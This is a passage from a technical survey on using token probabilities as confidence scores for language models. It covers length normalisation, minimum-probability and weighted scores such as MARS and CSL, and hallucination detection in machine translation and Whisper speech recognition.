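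The sequence probability can favor an empty translation over a good one because it falls with every extra token. If a model gives an empty translation a probability of 0.001 and each of the 20 tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.70, the product for the good translation is 0.0008, so the empty one scores higher. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) attributes part of the effect to label smoothing, a training technique designed to lower the probability of each correct token, by about 0.05. Without that reduction, each token in the example would have a probability of 0.75, the product would be 0.003, and the good translation would score higher.

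Averaging removes the bias towards short output, since 0.70 is far above 0.001. But the translation with the best average isn't necessarily the best translation. On about half of the test sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the output with the highest mean log-probability. These translations had roughly the right length but scored 36.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, slightly below the 37.0 for ordinary decoding without length correction.

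Quality rises with probability up to a point, then falls. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022), Meister and colleagues looked for that point. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) summarises their finding that it lies near the entropy of human writing, which is the average amount of information the writing carries. Text much more predictable than that gives readers too little new information. This applies to stories and conversation more than to short factual answers, where the right name can be predictable without making the answer worse.

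### Text, responses and events

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, argues that reading token probabilities as probabilities of events confuses different tasks. Its example is a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

A model that continues ordinary text about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time should match how often people write "heads" in that context. That probability might be 0.8 if writers mention heads more often than tails out of habit. A model that has to predict the next toss should always write "heads", because it will then be right 70% of the time. If it wrote "heads" with a probability of 0.7, it would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The ideal token probability for a prediction is therefore 1, even though the probability of the event is 0.7.

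Different stages of training push a model towards different targets. Pretraining rewards it for matching the distribution of text. Instruction tuning uses examples of helpful responses. Reinforcement learning rewards single responses, so the model earns the highest reward by putting all the probability on the best one. A model trained to that point would give its best guess a probability of 1, whether that guess had a 90% or a 30% chance of being right. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

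Wagner and Abend conclude that the overconfidence often found in post-trained models is not really a failure of calibration, because the probability of a response was never supposed to match the probability that it is correct. Pretraining alone wouldn't solve the problem either. They cite earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. And if a tenth of the population believes the Earth is flat, a model that matched what people say would produce that claim in a tenth of its responses.

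They recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the accurate answer to "How likely is heads?" is 70%, so answering well no longer conflicts with reporting uncertainty. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but think better models can overcome this.

The argument is strongest against treating the score as the probability that a response is correct. It is weaker against using the score to rank responses, where token probabilities did much better than stated probabilities in the test by Alves and Vermeersch. Post-training had evidently left some useful differences between token probabilities in that model.

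The gap between the probability of a response and the probability of the event it describes is easiest to see in games of chance, where the correct probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts about such games, five times in a plain version and five times in a version that specified a fair or random choice. They told the models to reply with only the result, so that no surrounding text would affect the probabilities.

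Both models answered "heads" to every request for a coin flip, with an average probability of at least 0.998. When asked to roll a die, both answered 4 every time. GPT-4.1 gave the 4 an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair, though the true chance is 0.17. When asked to pick a card uniformly at random, the DeepSeek model always chose the seven of hearts, with a probability of 0.994, though the true chance is 0.02. Yet in separate conversations, both models could state the correct odds.

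GPT-4.1's 0.96 measured how predictably the model writes "4" when asked to roll a die. Five runs per prompt is a small sample, but the logged probabilities show the bias directly. The runs didn't test error detection, because 4 is a valid roll.

### Why some signal about truth remains

Token probabilities should still carry some information about truth, because it is hard to predict text well without knowing facts. An encyclopedia article on Australia will name Canberra as the capital, and a model that has learned this will predict the article better than one that hasn't. Kauf and colleagues make the same point about everyday events: a model trained on text that pairs "actor" with "award" more often than with "battle" may learn that actors are more likely to win awards than battles.

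Pretraining also penalizes unfounded confidence. Suppose the next token in a text is someone's year of birth, and the model has learned only that it falls within a 50-year range. The training penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each year gets 0.02 and the penalty is 3.9. If it puts 0.9 on one guess and divides the rest among the other 49 years, the penalty is 0.1 when the guess is right and 6.2 when it is wrong, averaging 6.1. A well-trained base model should therefore give a low probability to any year it writes for a person it has learned little about, and a high one where the training text was clear.

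The multiple-choice tests by Holtzman and colleagues partly support this. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 model got 73.5% right when they took the option with the highest sequence probability, and 67.0% with the mean log-probability. When they scored the options without showing the model the question, it got 36.2%, so most of its success must have come from how well the answer fitted the question. But they also noticed that many of the easy questions had stock answers, such as the standard account of how clouds form. On the harder set, the model got 40.2% with the sequence probability and 43.2% with the mean log-probability.

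True statements are often repeated, so predictability and truth correlate for much of what people ask about. The correlation is weakest for popular errors, and for obscure facts where post-training has trained the model to give a firm answer anyway. These confident false answers are common enough to matter in practice.

Any signal about truth is mainly in the probabilities of the tokens that determine which fact is stated. In a 20-token sentence about someone's birth, the year may be the only such token, and it counts for one twentieth of the average.

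## How averaging hides a single doubtful token, and what replaces it

When one token decides whether a response is true, averaging over all the tokens gives that token less weight as the response gets longer. If a model writes a one-token name with a probability of 0.2 and every other token with a probability of 0.99, the average is about 0.91 for a 10-token response and 0.98 for a 100-token response.

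| Tokens in the response | 5 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sequence probability | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Sequence probability if the name also had 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

The doubtful name lowers the average token probability by 0.79 divided by the number of tokens. With five tokens this is 0.16, a noticeable drop. With 500 it is 0.0016, which is less than the average would fall if the other tokens had a probability of 0.988 instead of 0.99. The length-normalised likelihood drops further in the short response, but at 500 tokens the name barely changes it either.

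The doubtful name makes the sequence probability about five times smaller, however long the response is. But ordinary tokens lower it too, and 160 tokens at 0.99 lower it as much as one token at 0.2. A 500-token response with no doubtful token therefore gets 0.007, far below the 0.19 of the five-token response with a doubtful name.

### The dispute over dividing by length

The length-normalised likelihood divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens, which can change how responses rank only when their lengths differ. Researchers disagree about whether normalising helps.

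Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, argue for dividing the entropy of a sequence by its length. The entropy of a whole sequence is the sum of the entropies at each position, so longer sequences tend to have more of it. Entropy per token puts long and short outputs on the same scale.

They tested this on speech recognition and on translation from English to German, using ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models that predict together. Their measure was the prediction-rejection ratio. It tracks how quickly the quality of the remaining outputs rises as one discards the most uncertain ones, and is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect order. These are the results for the log-probability of the ensemble's top output:

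| Test set | Undivided | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 0.563 | 0.685 |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 0.544 | 0.760 |
| Meetings | 0.266 | 0.668 |
| News translation | 0.307 | 0.466 |
| Medical translation | 0.336 | 0.455 |

Dividing by length helped on all five. It also helped in most tests of whether uncertainty can reveal input unlike the training data. Malinin and Gales report one exception, in which they fed French sentences to the English–German system. Dividing by length lowered the AUROC of the log-probability score for detecting the French input from 0.51 to 0.22, which is much worse than guessing. The system tended to copy the French sentence instead of translating it, and copied text is very predictable. Malinin and Gales suggest that a long sentence is likely to contain a few tokens that the system fails to copy, and that dividing by length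 dilutes their effect on the score.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue against dividing by length. Their theory starts from scoring rules, which penalise a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative log-probability of the outcome. Its expected value is the entropy over all possible responses, which one can only estimate by sampling many of them. Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the outcome is the model's most probable string, and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then one minus the probability of that string, with no adjustment for length.

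Finding the most probable string exactly would take too long, so they use the greedy response as a stand-in and call the resulting score G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

This is the negative logarithm of the greedy response's sequence probability. The tests covered trivia questions, questions typed into Google and elementary maths problems, and used base and post-trained versions of three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered once in short phrases and once in full sentences. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

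| Form of answer | Who marked it | Divided by length | Undivided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | Word overlap with the reference answer | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Short phrase | A language model | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Full sentence | A language model | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The undivided score, G-NLL, was better in all 18 combinations of model, answer form and marking method. The gap was at most 0.015 for short phrases but reached 0.12 for full sentences, where lengths vary more and the tokens that carry the answer are a smaller share of the total. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since most tokens are near-certain and the few uncertain ones affect a sum more than an average. G-NLL also had a slightly higher average AUROC than the best of five methods that sampled ten responses each (0.72 against 0.71), though its AUROC of 0.62 on full sentences is weak.

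Neither theory shows which score is better at finding errors, because both describe how widely a model spreads its probability over strings, and a string can be improbable because of its wording rather than because it is wrong. The experiments probably got different results because they used different tasks.

In translation and speech recognition, every word counts towards quality. Word error rate, the standard measure for transcripts, is the number of errors per word, so a 50-word transcript with two errors scores better than a ten-word transcript with one. A per-token score suits this kind of measure. An answer to a trivia question, however, is right or wrong as a whole, usually because of one name or number. Adding near-certain words around that name or number raises the length-normalised likelihood without making the answer more likely to be correct.

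It also matters whether long responses are worse than short ones. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured this in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* for open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, longer solutions were wrong more often. In translation, quality mostly depended little on length, because the source sentence determines how long the output is. There were exceptions, such as a German–English set on which quality by one measure fell with length more than half as steeply as accuracy did on the maths problems. An undivided score penalises length, which happens to suit the maths problems but is unfair to long translations.

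The type of task doesn't fully explain which score works better. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* compares both scores on three question-answering sets with three models. The undivided score was slightly better on trivia, by less than 0.01 AUROC. Dividing was better on the other two sets for every model, by 0.01 to 0.04, and one of these sets was Natural Questions, the source of the Google questions that Aichberger and colleagues used. The two papers used different models and prompts, and marked answers differently. Both scores come from the same list of token probabilities, so the easiest way to choose is to compute both on marked answers from the task at hand.

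### Removing the remaining dependence on length

A score divided by length still depends on length. In the dilution example, the length-normalised likelihood rises from 0.72 to 0.99 as the response grows. Vashurin and colleagues found the same tendency in real output. For Llama 3.1 8B translating from German, uncertainty measured by the undivided score rose steeply with length. Perplexity fell with length about a sixth as steeply, so dividing removed most of the dependence but reversed its direction.

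Their correction has two steps. They collect a sample of responses and fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the number of tokens $n$. They then subtract the line's prediction from the score of each new response:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha n + \beta)$$

A response now counts as uncertain only if it is more uncertain than usual for its length. But where quality depends on length, this correction would discard useful information. For summaries and maths problems, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit another line that predicts quality from length, and subtract the predicted quality as well. Fitting that line requires marked answers, which the first correction does not need.

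In translation, where quality was measured by a standard automatic metric, the correction raised the prediction-rejection ratio by an average of 0.09 for the undivided score and 0.05 for perplexity. On GSM8K, it raised the ratio by 0.09 for perplexity and did not change it for the undivided score. This fits the explanation above, since the undivided score already penalised long solutions, which were more often wrong. The gains were small for summaries, and Finnish–English translation showed little or no gain. The paper acknowledges that a straight line may also be too simple for dialogue or multi-step reasoning.

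A corrected score still counts every token equally, even though a doubtful name matters more than a doubtful adverb. The other replacements for the average are meant to find the tokens that matter.

### The least certain token

The simplest replacement is the minimum token probability, $\min_i p_i$, which requires only the token probabilities. In the dilution example, it is 0.2 at every length.

The weakness of using the minimum token probability is that the least probable token may be harmless. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, writes "Curiously, the capital of Australia is Sydney." It gives "Curiously" a probability of 0.05, because few answers begin that way, and "Sydney" 0.45. The two punctuation marks have 0.97 each, "the" has 0.98, and the other four words have 0.99 each. Another model writes the same sentence with "Canberra" instead of "Sydney", at 0.95, and all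 the other probabilities are unchanged. Both responses have a minimum of 0.05, although only the second is correct.

| Score | "… is Sydney." (false) | "… is Canberra." (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the city's name alone | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Both sentences have the same minimum because it comes from "Curiously". That word also lowers the length-normalised likelihood. Without it and its comma, the false sentence scored 0.88. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) built a confidence filter for customer support at the bank Capital One. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, they object to the length-normalised likelihood because one unusual word can lower the score of an otherwise certain response. The opposite complaint, that averaging hides doubt, is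 also fair. In a short response, one improbable token has a large effect whether or not it matters, and in a long one it has almost none.

The minimum token probability also depends on length, because each extra token is another chance of a low value. If one token in a hundred is an unusual but harmless word choice, the chance that a response contains at least one is 5% for five tokens, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. A long response will therefore usually have a low minimum whether or not it is true.

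In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared the minimum token probability with the arithmetic mean on ten datasets, using free-form answers generated with greedy decoding. For the base model Mistral-7B, the minimum over the whole response had a higher AUROC than the mean on seven datasets. It scored 0.82 on trivia, against 0.76 for the mean, and 0.82 on maths problems, against 0.66. For the post-trained version, the minimum beat the mean on only one dataset, by 0.01. It scored 0.59 on trivia, against 0.60 for the mean, and 0.50 on maths problems, against 0.56.

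A likely reason is that a post-trained model puts more conversational wording around its answers, which adds more harmless choices between words. Orgad and colleagues' results support this: when they took the minimum over only the answer's tokens, the post-trained model reached 0.74 on trivia and 0.75 on maths problems.

### The margin between the top two tokens

A token probability of 0.45 can mean different things. The model may have given its second choice 0.41, or it may have spread the other 0.55 thinly over many tokens. The margin separates these cases by subtracting the probability of the second most probable token from that of the most probable one:

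$$m_i = p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}$$

In the earlier example with three candidate cities, "Sydney" had a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.41, a margin of 0.04. If the runner-up had been at 0.05, the margin would have been 0.40. To score a whole response, one can take the smallest margin or average the margins, but these scores have the same problems as the minimum and average token probabilities.

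The margin requires the probabilities of at least two candidate tokens at each position, which some commercial interfaces don't return. Neither Orgad and colleagues nor the papers that propose the weighted scores described below tested the margin, so they don't report its gain over the average.

A small margin also doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty about the facts. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) gives the example of a request for a historical American president. The model may assign similar probabilities to "Barack" and "George", and either could begin a correct answer. The same happens with two equally good ways to start a sentence. The minimum token probability has this problem too, since both candidates have probabilities well below 1.

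The paper proposes using the logits to distinguish a model that has learned several good answers from one that has learned none. In its scheme, high logits for several tokens mean that the model has learned more than one suitable answer, while low logits overall mean that it lacks knowledge, even if one token stands out. This method requires the logits themselves because softmax discards this information, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

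### Scoring only the answer

In the table of the two Australian sentences, the probability of the city's name separates the true sentence from the false one far better than any other score. This matches the advantage Alves and Vermeersch found in scoring only the short answer.

Orgad and colleagues define the answer tokens as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the response is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table below gives AUROC for post-trained Mistral-7B on six of the ten datasets.

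| Task | Mean, whole response | Mean, answer only | Minimum, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Maths problems | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Whether a film review is positive | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Which noun a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

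Averaging over only the answer improved the AUROC on six of the ten datasets, often by 0.1 or more, and lowered it on four. No obvious rule predicts when it fails. Film reviews and the last task in the table both have few possible labels, yet the AUROC rose by 0.30 on one and fell by 0.05 on the other.

On four of the six tasks in the table, the minimum over the answer matched the mean or beat it by a few hundredths. On the other two, both did equally poorly. Answers are usually too short to leave much room for a harmless rare word, but they can still contain near-certain tokens, such as the later pieces of a name, which raise the mean but not the minimum.

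The main difficulty is finding the answer within the response. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Orgad and colleagues used simple rules. For open questions, they first searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked post-trained Mistral-7B to copy out the short answer, tried up to five times, and dropped the question if every attempt failed. A deployed system has no reference answer to search for, so it would have to use a model for every open question. This seems feasible because the four models in the study extracted the answer from their own output 95–99% of the time on 1,000 trivia questions. It requires another model call per response, unless the output format already puts the answer in its own field.

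For multiple-choice questions, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) uses the highest probability at the position of the single token that indicates which option the model chose. When the search for this token failed, the researchers set the score to zero and marked the response as wrong. This is reasonable in practice, but it counts every unreadable response as a wrong answer that correctly received low confidence.

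Answer-only scores suit questions with one short answer. Huang and colleagues point out that in answers of several sentences, correctness doesn't depend on a few key tokens. Choosing which tokens to score also doesn't help if the model gives the false answer a high probability. For example, if "Sydney" had a probability of 0.95, the answer-only score would be 0.95 too.

### Weighting tokens by meaning

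Instead of dropping the other tokens, one can keep them all and give more weight to those that matter. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, short for Meaning-Aware Response Scoring, raise each token probability to the power of its own weight:

$$\text{MARS} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{2n} + \frac{u_i}{2}$$

Here $u_i$ is the importance of token $i$, and the importances add up to 1. If every token were equally important, each weight would be $1/n$ and the result would be the length-normalised likelihood. The formula spreads half of the total weight evenly across the tokens and divides the other half according to each token's importance to the meaning.

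To estimate importance, Bakman and colleagues split the response into phrases and hide one phrase at a time. A model trained to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent then compares the shortened response with the original. The less equivalent it scores them, the more important the hidden phrase is. A softmax with a very low temperature of 0.01 converts these scores into importance weights, giving almost all the weight to the most important phrase. Each phrase's weight is split equally among its tokens.

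In the sentence about Sydney, the city's name would probably get nearly all the importance. With nine tokens, its weight would be 1/18 + 1/2, or about 0.56, and each of the others would have about 0.06. The false sentence scores 0.54 and the true one 0.82. The gap is 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the length-normalised likelihood, although "Curiously" still lowers both scores a little. MARS also limits how much extra tokens can hide a doubtful one. If the doubtful name in this section's first example had all the importance, the score would be 0.38 with five tokens and 0.44 with 50 or 500.

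Bakman and colleagues tested MARS on three question sets with five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. MARS improved on the length-normalised likelihood in all 15 cases, by 0.028 AUROC on average. The largest gain was from 0.68 to 0.74, for Llama 2 13B on trivia, and the smallest was 0.004. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and compares their meanings, still scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher than MARS on trivia.

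The later tokens of a name are often near-certain, as with "New York", so Bakman and colleagues also tested ways to divide a phrase's importance among its tokens. For Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, assigning all of a phrase's importance to its least certain token gave an AUROC of 0.75, the same as sharing it equally. Assigning it all to the most certain token gave 0.70, no better than the length-normalised likelihood. A weighted score's performance therefore depends on which tokens within a name get the weight, as well as on which name gets it.

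Running the equivalence model once per phrase would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model to find the phrases and score their importance in one pass. It adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory of a 7-billion-parameter model. MARS needs only the question, the response and the token probabilities, not access to the language model's internals.

It worked less well on 415 medical questions, where the AUROC rose only from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical answers need explanations of several sentences, while general-knowledge questions mostly need one. When a response makes more than one important claim, there may be no single phrase that should get most of the weight.

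### Weighting tokens by attention

*Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (CSL) takes the weights from the language model. When a model processes a token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much it draws on each. It does this in parallel in many components called attention heads, of which the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 1,600.

After the model has answered, CSL shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. It ignores the verdict. Instead, it records how much attention $a_i$ the last token of this prompt pays to each token of the answer, and uses that as the weight:

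$$\text{CSL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

If all tokens get equal attention, the score is the mean log-probability. The weights depend on the question. In the paper's example, a response says that Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969. The date gets more attention if the question was when they landed, and the names get more if the question was who landed.

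Many heads track things like grammar, so averaging over all of them would blur the weights. The researchers computed the score separately with each head on 1,000 marked questions and kept the ten heads with the highest AUROC. On the remaining questions, CSL beat the mean log-probability for all three models on all three datasets. The gains in AUROC ranged from 0.008 to 0.056 and averaged 0.023. The largest was for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, from 0.71 to 0.77.

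These gains are similar in size to those of MARS, but CSL also needs access to the model's attention weights, which in practice means developers have to run an open model themselves. They also need marked answers to choose the attention heads. The extra computation is small, since the model only has to process one more prompt.

Part of the benefit depends on choosing the heads using questions similar to those being scored. Choosing them on CoQA, a set of conversations about a given text, and then scoring answers to trivia and Natural Questions produced average gains of only 0.007 to 0.017. The prompt is also specific to question answering and would have to change for other tasks. Some of the selected heads give more weight to tokens that a person wouldn't consider important, so it can be hard to explain why a particular answer scored low.

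## Use in machine translation and speech recognition

Average token probability works better as a confidence score for translation and transcription than for open questions because the input largely determines the output. A translation has to keep the meaning of the source, which leaves some choice of wording, and a transcript should contain the words the speaker said, which leaves almost no choice. When a model spreads its probability over several next words, it is probably because the input is hard to make out, not because there are many good ways to continue. Whether the input is true doesn't matter either, since a faithful translation of a false sentence is still correct.

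This reasoning fails when the input has little influence on the output. Translation systems and speech recognisers can produce fluent text that barely depends on the source, and such text can be very predictable. In these fields, "hallucination" usually means output of this kind.

### Finding invented translations

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied hallucinations that arise without tampering with the data. They trained a small German–English translation model (77 million parameters) and had it translate about 1.3 million unseen sentences. Hallucinations are rare in such data, so they ran ten detectors and sampled the translations that each one scored worst. Professional translators judged 2,048 of the resulting 3,415 translations correct, found lesser errors in 1,073 and marked 294 as hallucinations.

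A translation counted as a hallucination only if it was detached from the source, as when a sentence about expensive bus and metro tickets in Stockholm became one about a hotel near the train station. A mistranslated name didn't count. Of the 294 hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 were largely detached and 86 repeated words or phrases.

| Detector | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
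| Mean log-probability | The model's confidence | Best of those that need no human translation |
| COMET | Quality, judged against a human translation | About equal to mean log-probability |
| chrF | Character overlap with a human translation | Worse than mean log-probability |
| COMET-QE | Quality, predicted without a human translation | Poor overall, good on repetition |
| Ignored source words | Share of source words that get little attention | Second to mean log-probability |
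| Attention to the end of the source | Share of attention on the end-of-text token | Flagged mostly correct translations |
| Disagreement | Difference from ten alternative translations | Fairly good |
| Repeated phrases | Phrases repeated more often than in the source | 32 of the 86 repetitive cases, no false alarms |
| Repeated translations | The same output for different sources | 10 hallucinations, 37 false alarms |
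| Trained word detector | Share of words that look replaced | Flagged mostly correct translations |

COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model, predicts a translation's quality using only the source text and the translation. It detected fewer than half as many hallucinations as the mean log-probability did. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that such models can't distinguish terrible translations from mediocre ones because their training data contains few terrible ones. On repetitive output, however, COMET-QE beat the mean log-probability and matched COMET, the best detector for that kind of output.

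The score also worked for choosing which translations to redo. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low mean log-probabilities, generated ten alternatives for each and used COMET-QE to select one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. The 33% that were already correct had been flagged unnecessarily, but a false alarm does little harm when it only leads to another translation.

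### What replaced it in translation

Dale, Voita and colleagues used the same model and translations to test a more direct measure of detachment in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022). Their method, ALTI+, traces each token of the translation back through the model's layers to estimate how much of it came from the source sentence, then averages this share over the translation. They also tried two external models. LaBSE turns sentences in different languages into vectors and compares them, and XNLI estimates whether the source and the translation imply each other.

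The table gives AUROC and precision at 90% recall. The second metric is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.83 | 14% | 0.94 | 31% |
| ALTI+ | 0.85 | 13% | 0.99 | 67% |
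| COMET-QE | 0.70 | 14% | 0.66 | 6% |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 26% | 0.99 | 70% |
| XNLI | 0.91 | 24% | 0.99 | 60% |

ALTI+ was about twice as precise as the mean log-probability at detecting translations fully detached from the source. It was no better across all hallucinations, possibly because it is also an average. If half of a translation follows the source, the average source contribution can still appear normal.

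Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in the data, or 9.5% of the translations, so the 14% precision of the earlier winner, mean log-probability, is only slightly better than picking translations at random. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, a reviewer would have to read about 2,090 of the 3,415 translations using mean log-probability, or about 1,120 using LaBSE.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the translation model was small even for its time and detectors have since improved. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a detector based on BLASER 2.0-QE as the state of the art and uses it on translations by large language models. BLASER 2.0-QE, like LaBSE, compares the meanings of the source and the translation.

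Another replacement is a detector trained on labelled errors. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) corrupted correct English translations of Sinhala sentences, for instance by swapping names or replacing words with their opposites, and trained a model to find the changes. On new sentences, the model had an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.88 for both LaBSE and the log-probability not divided by length. When the three scores were combined with tuned weights, the log-probability got a weight of zero.

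The trained detector had an advantage because its training data contained the same kinds of artificial error. A version trained without the Sinhala source still reached 0.85, so many of the errors must have been detectable from odd English alone. The comparison doesn't show how the detectors would rank on natural hallucinations.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran eight translation systems on real sentences. Translations that the detector flagged tended to have lower log-probabilities, but the rank correlation was only −0.10 for one of the strongest systems and −0.44 for one of the weakest. Nobody checked these flags by hand. If they are mostly right, better systems make most of their remaining errors with high confidence.

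### Whisper's decoding loop

Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, has the average built into its decoding procedure. It processes audio in windows of 30 seconds, and a bad transcript of one window can spoil the next. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe a loop that is meant to catch such failures:

1. The program transcribes the window at a temperature of 0. It uses beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial transcripts at each step instead of only one.
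2. It computes the mean log-probability of the transcript's tokens. A value below −1.0 counts as a failure.
3. It compresses the transcript with gzip, a standard compression program. If the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, that also counts as a failure.
4. After either failure, it raises the temperature by 0.2 and tries again, up to a temperature of 1.0. This allows six attempts in all.
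5. It checks for silence using a special no-speech token. If this token has a probability above 0.6 and the mean log-probability is below −1.0, the program treats the window as containing no speech.
6. It moves the window forward to the last point in time that the model marked in the transcript. If the temperature was below 0.5, the finished text becomes context for the next window.

A mean log-probability threshold of −1.0 is lenient, since it corresponds to a length-normalised likelihood of about 0.37. Suppose a transcript has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each and an invented phrase of ten tokens with a probability of 0.2 each. Its mean log-probability is −0.36, so it passes. The ten tokens would need probabilities below about 0.008 for the transcript to fail. The test can therefore catch a window that is doubtful throughout, but it can miss a doubtful phrase in an otherwise clear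 recording.

Radford and colleagues added the parts of the procedure one at a time and measured word error rates on seven sets of long recordings. Beam search lowered the average from 11.0% to 10.6%. Adding retries at higher temperatures changed none of the seven results at the reported precision. The silence check lowered the average to 10.2%. The recordings were of people talking, so the results provide little evidence of how the loop handles long stretches without speech.

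### Why repetition needs its own test

A looping transcript can pass the log-probability test because repeated text is predictable. The compression test is meant to catch such transcripts. Gzip stores a repeated phrase once and then refers back to it, so a transcript full of loops shrinks far more than a transcript of ordinary speech.

Dividing a transcript's log-probability by its length can lead a speech recogniser to produce long, repetitive transcripts. Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, trained a recogniser on audiobooks and ran it on 39,323 short clips of British conversation. For 170 of them it produced at least 200 characters, typically the same syllables repeated. Its beam search chose between candidate transcripts by their length-normalised log-probability, which favours a candidate with many high-probability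 tokens at the end.

Without the division, only 11 of the 170 clips still produced such long output. But the word error rate on audiobooks rose from 4.7% to 6.7%, because the search favoured transcripts that were too short. A better remedy was to use a separate model to predict the transcript's length from the audio, and to cut off transcripts at 1.3 times that length. This left 10 of the 170 cases and didn't change the audiobook error rate.

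Neither compression nor length can be used to detect a short invented sentence. For example, Whisper often transcribes music or noise as "thank you for watching", a stock phrase in online videos that contains no repetition.

### How often Whisper writes over silence

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran three OpenAI versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech, for which the correct transcript was empty. All three versions produced output for every clip, although sometimes only a full stop. The table shows how often the output contained words.

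| Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone (42) | 86% | 62% | 60% |
| Music (600) | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Other sounds (1,168) | 99% | 90% | 81% |

Some of the music may contain singing, but the other clips have the same problem. Zolkepli used greedy decoding with no retries, so this experiment measured what the model does without its safety checks and didn't test the three signals. Many users also run Whisper without these checks, because vLLM and similar programs don't implement Whisper's own loop. According to Zolkepli, vLLM has no setting for any of the three thresholds.

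Reported hallucination rates vary widely with the clips and with what counts as output. *AURA* (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 98% of a set of city sounds, or 89% after standardising the text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the same model produced text for 40% of non-speech clips. It also cites a study of recorded speech in which about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained unsupported content, and roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading.

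Newer recognisers also have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR on noise, and each produced text for 25% of the files.

### Testing the three signals

Aparin, Popov and colleagues applied the silence check with its default thresholds to 26,963 clips of noise and everyday sounds in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). The check failed to suppress 73% of the clips for Whisper small and 87% for large-v3. A few clips did contain voices, but removing those with speech, music or other human sounds from one of the collections hardly changed that collection's failure rate. According to the paper, invented text often has a high mean log-probability while the no-speech token has a low probability.

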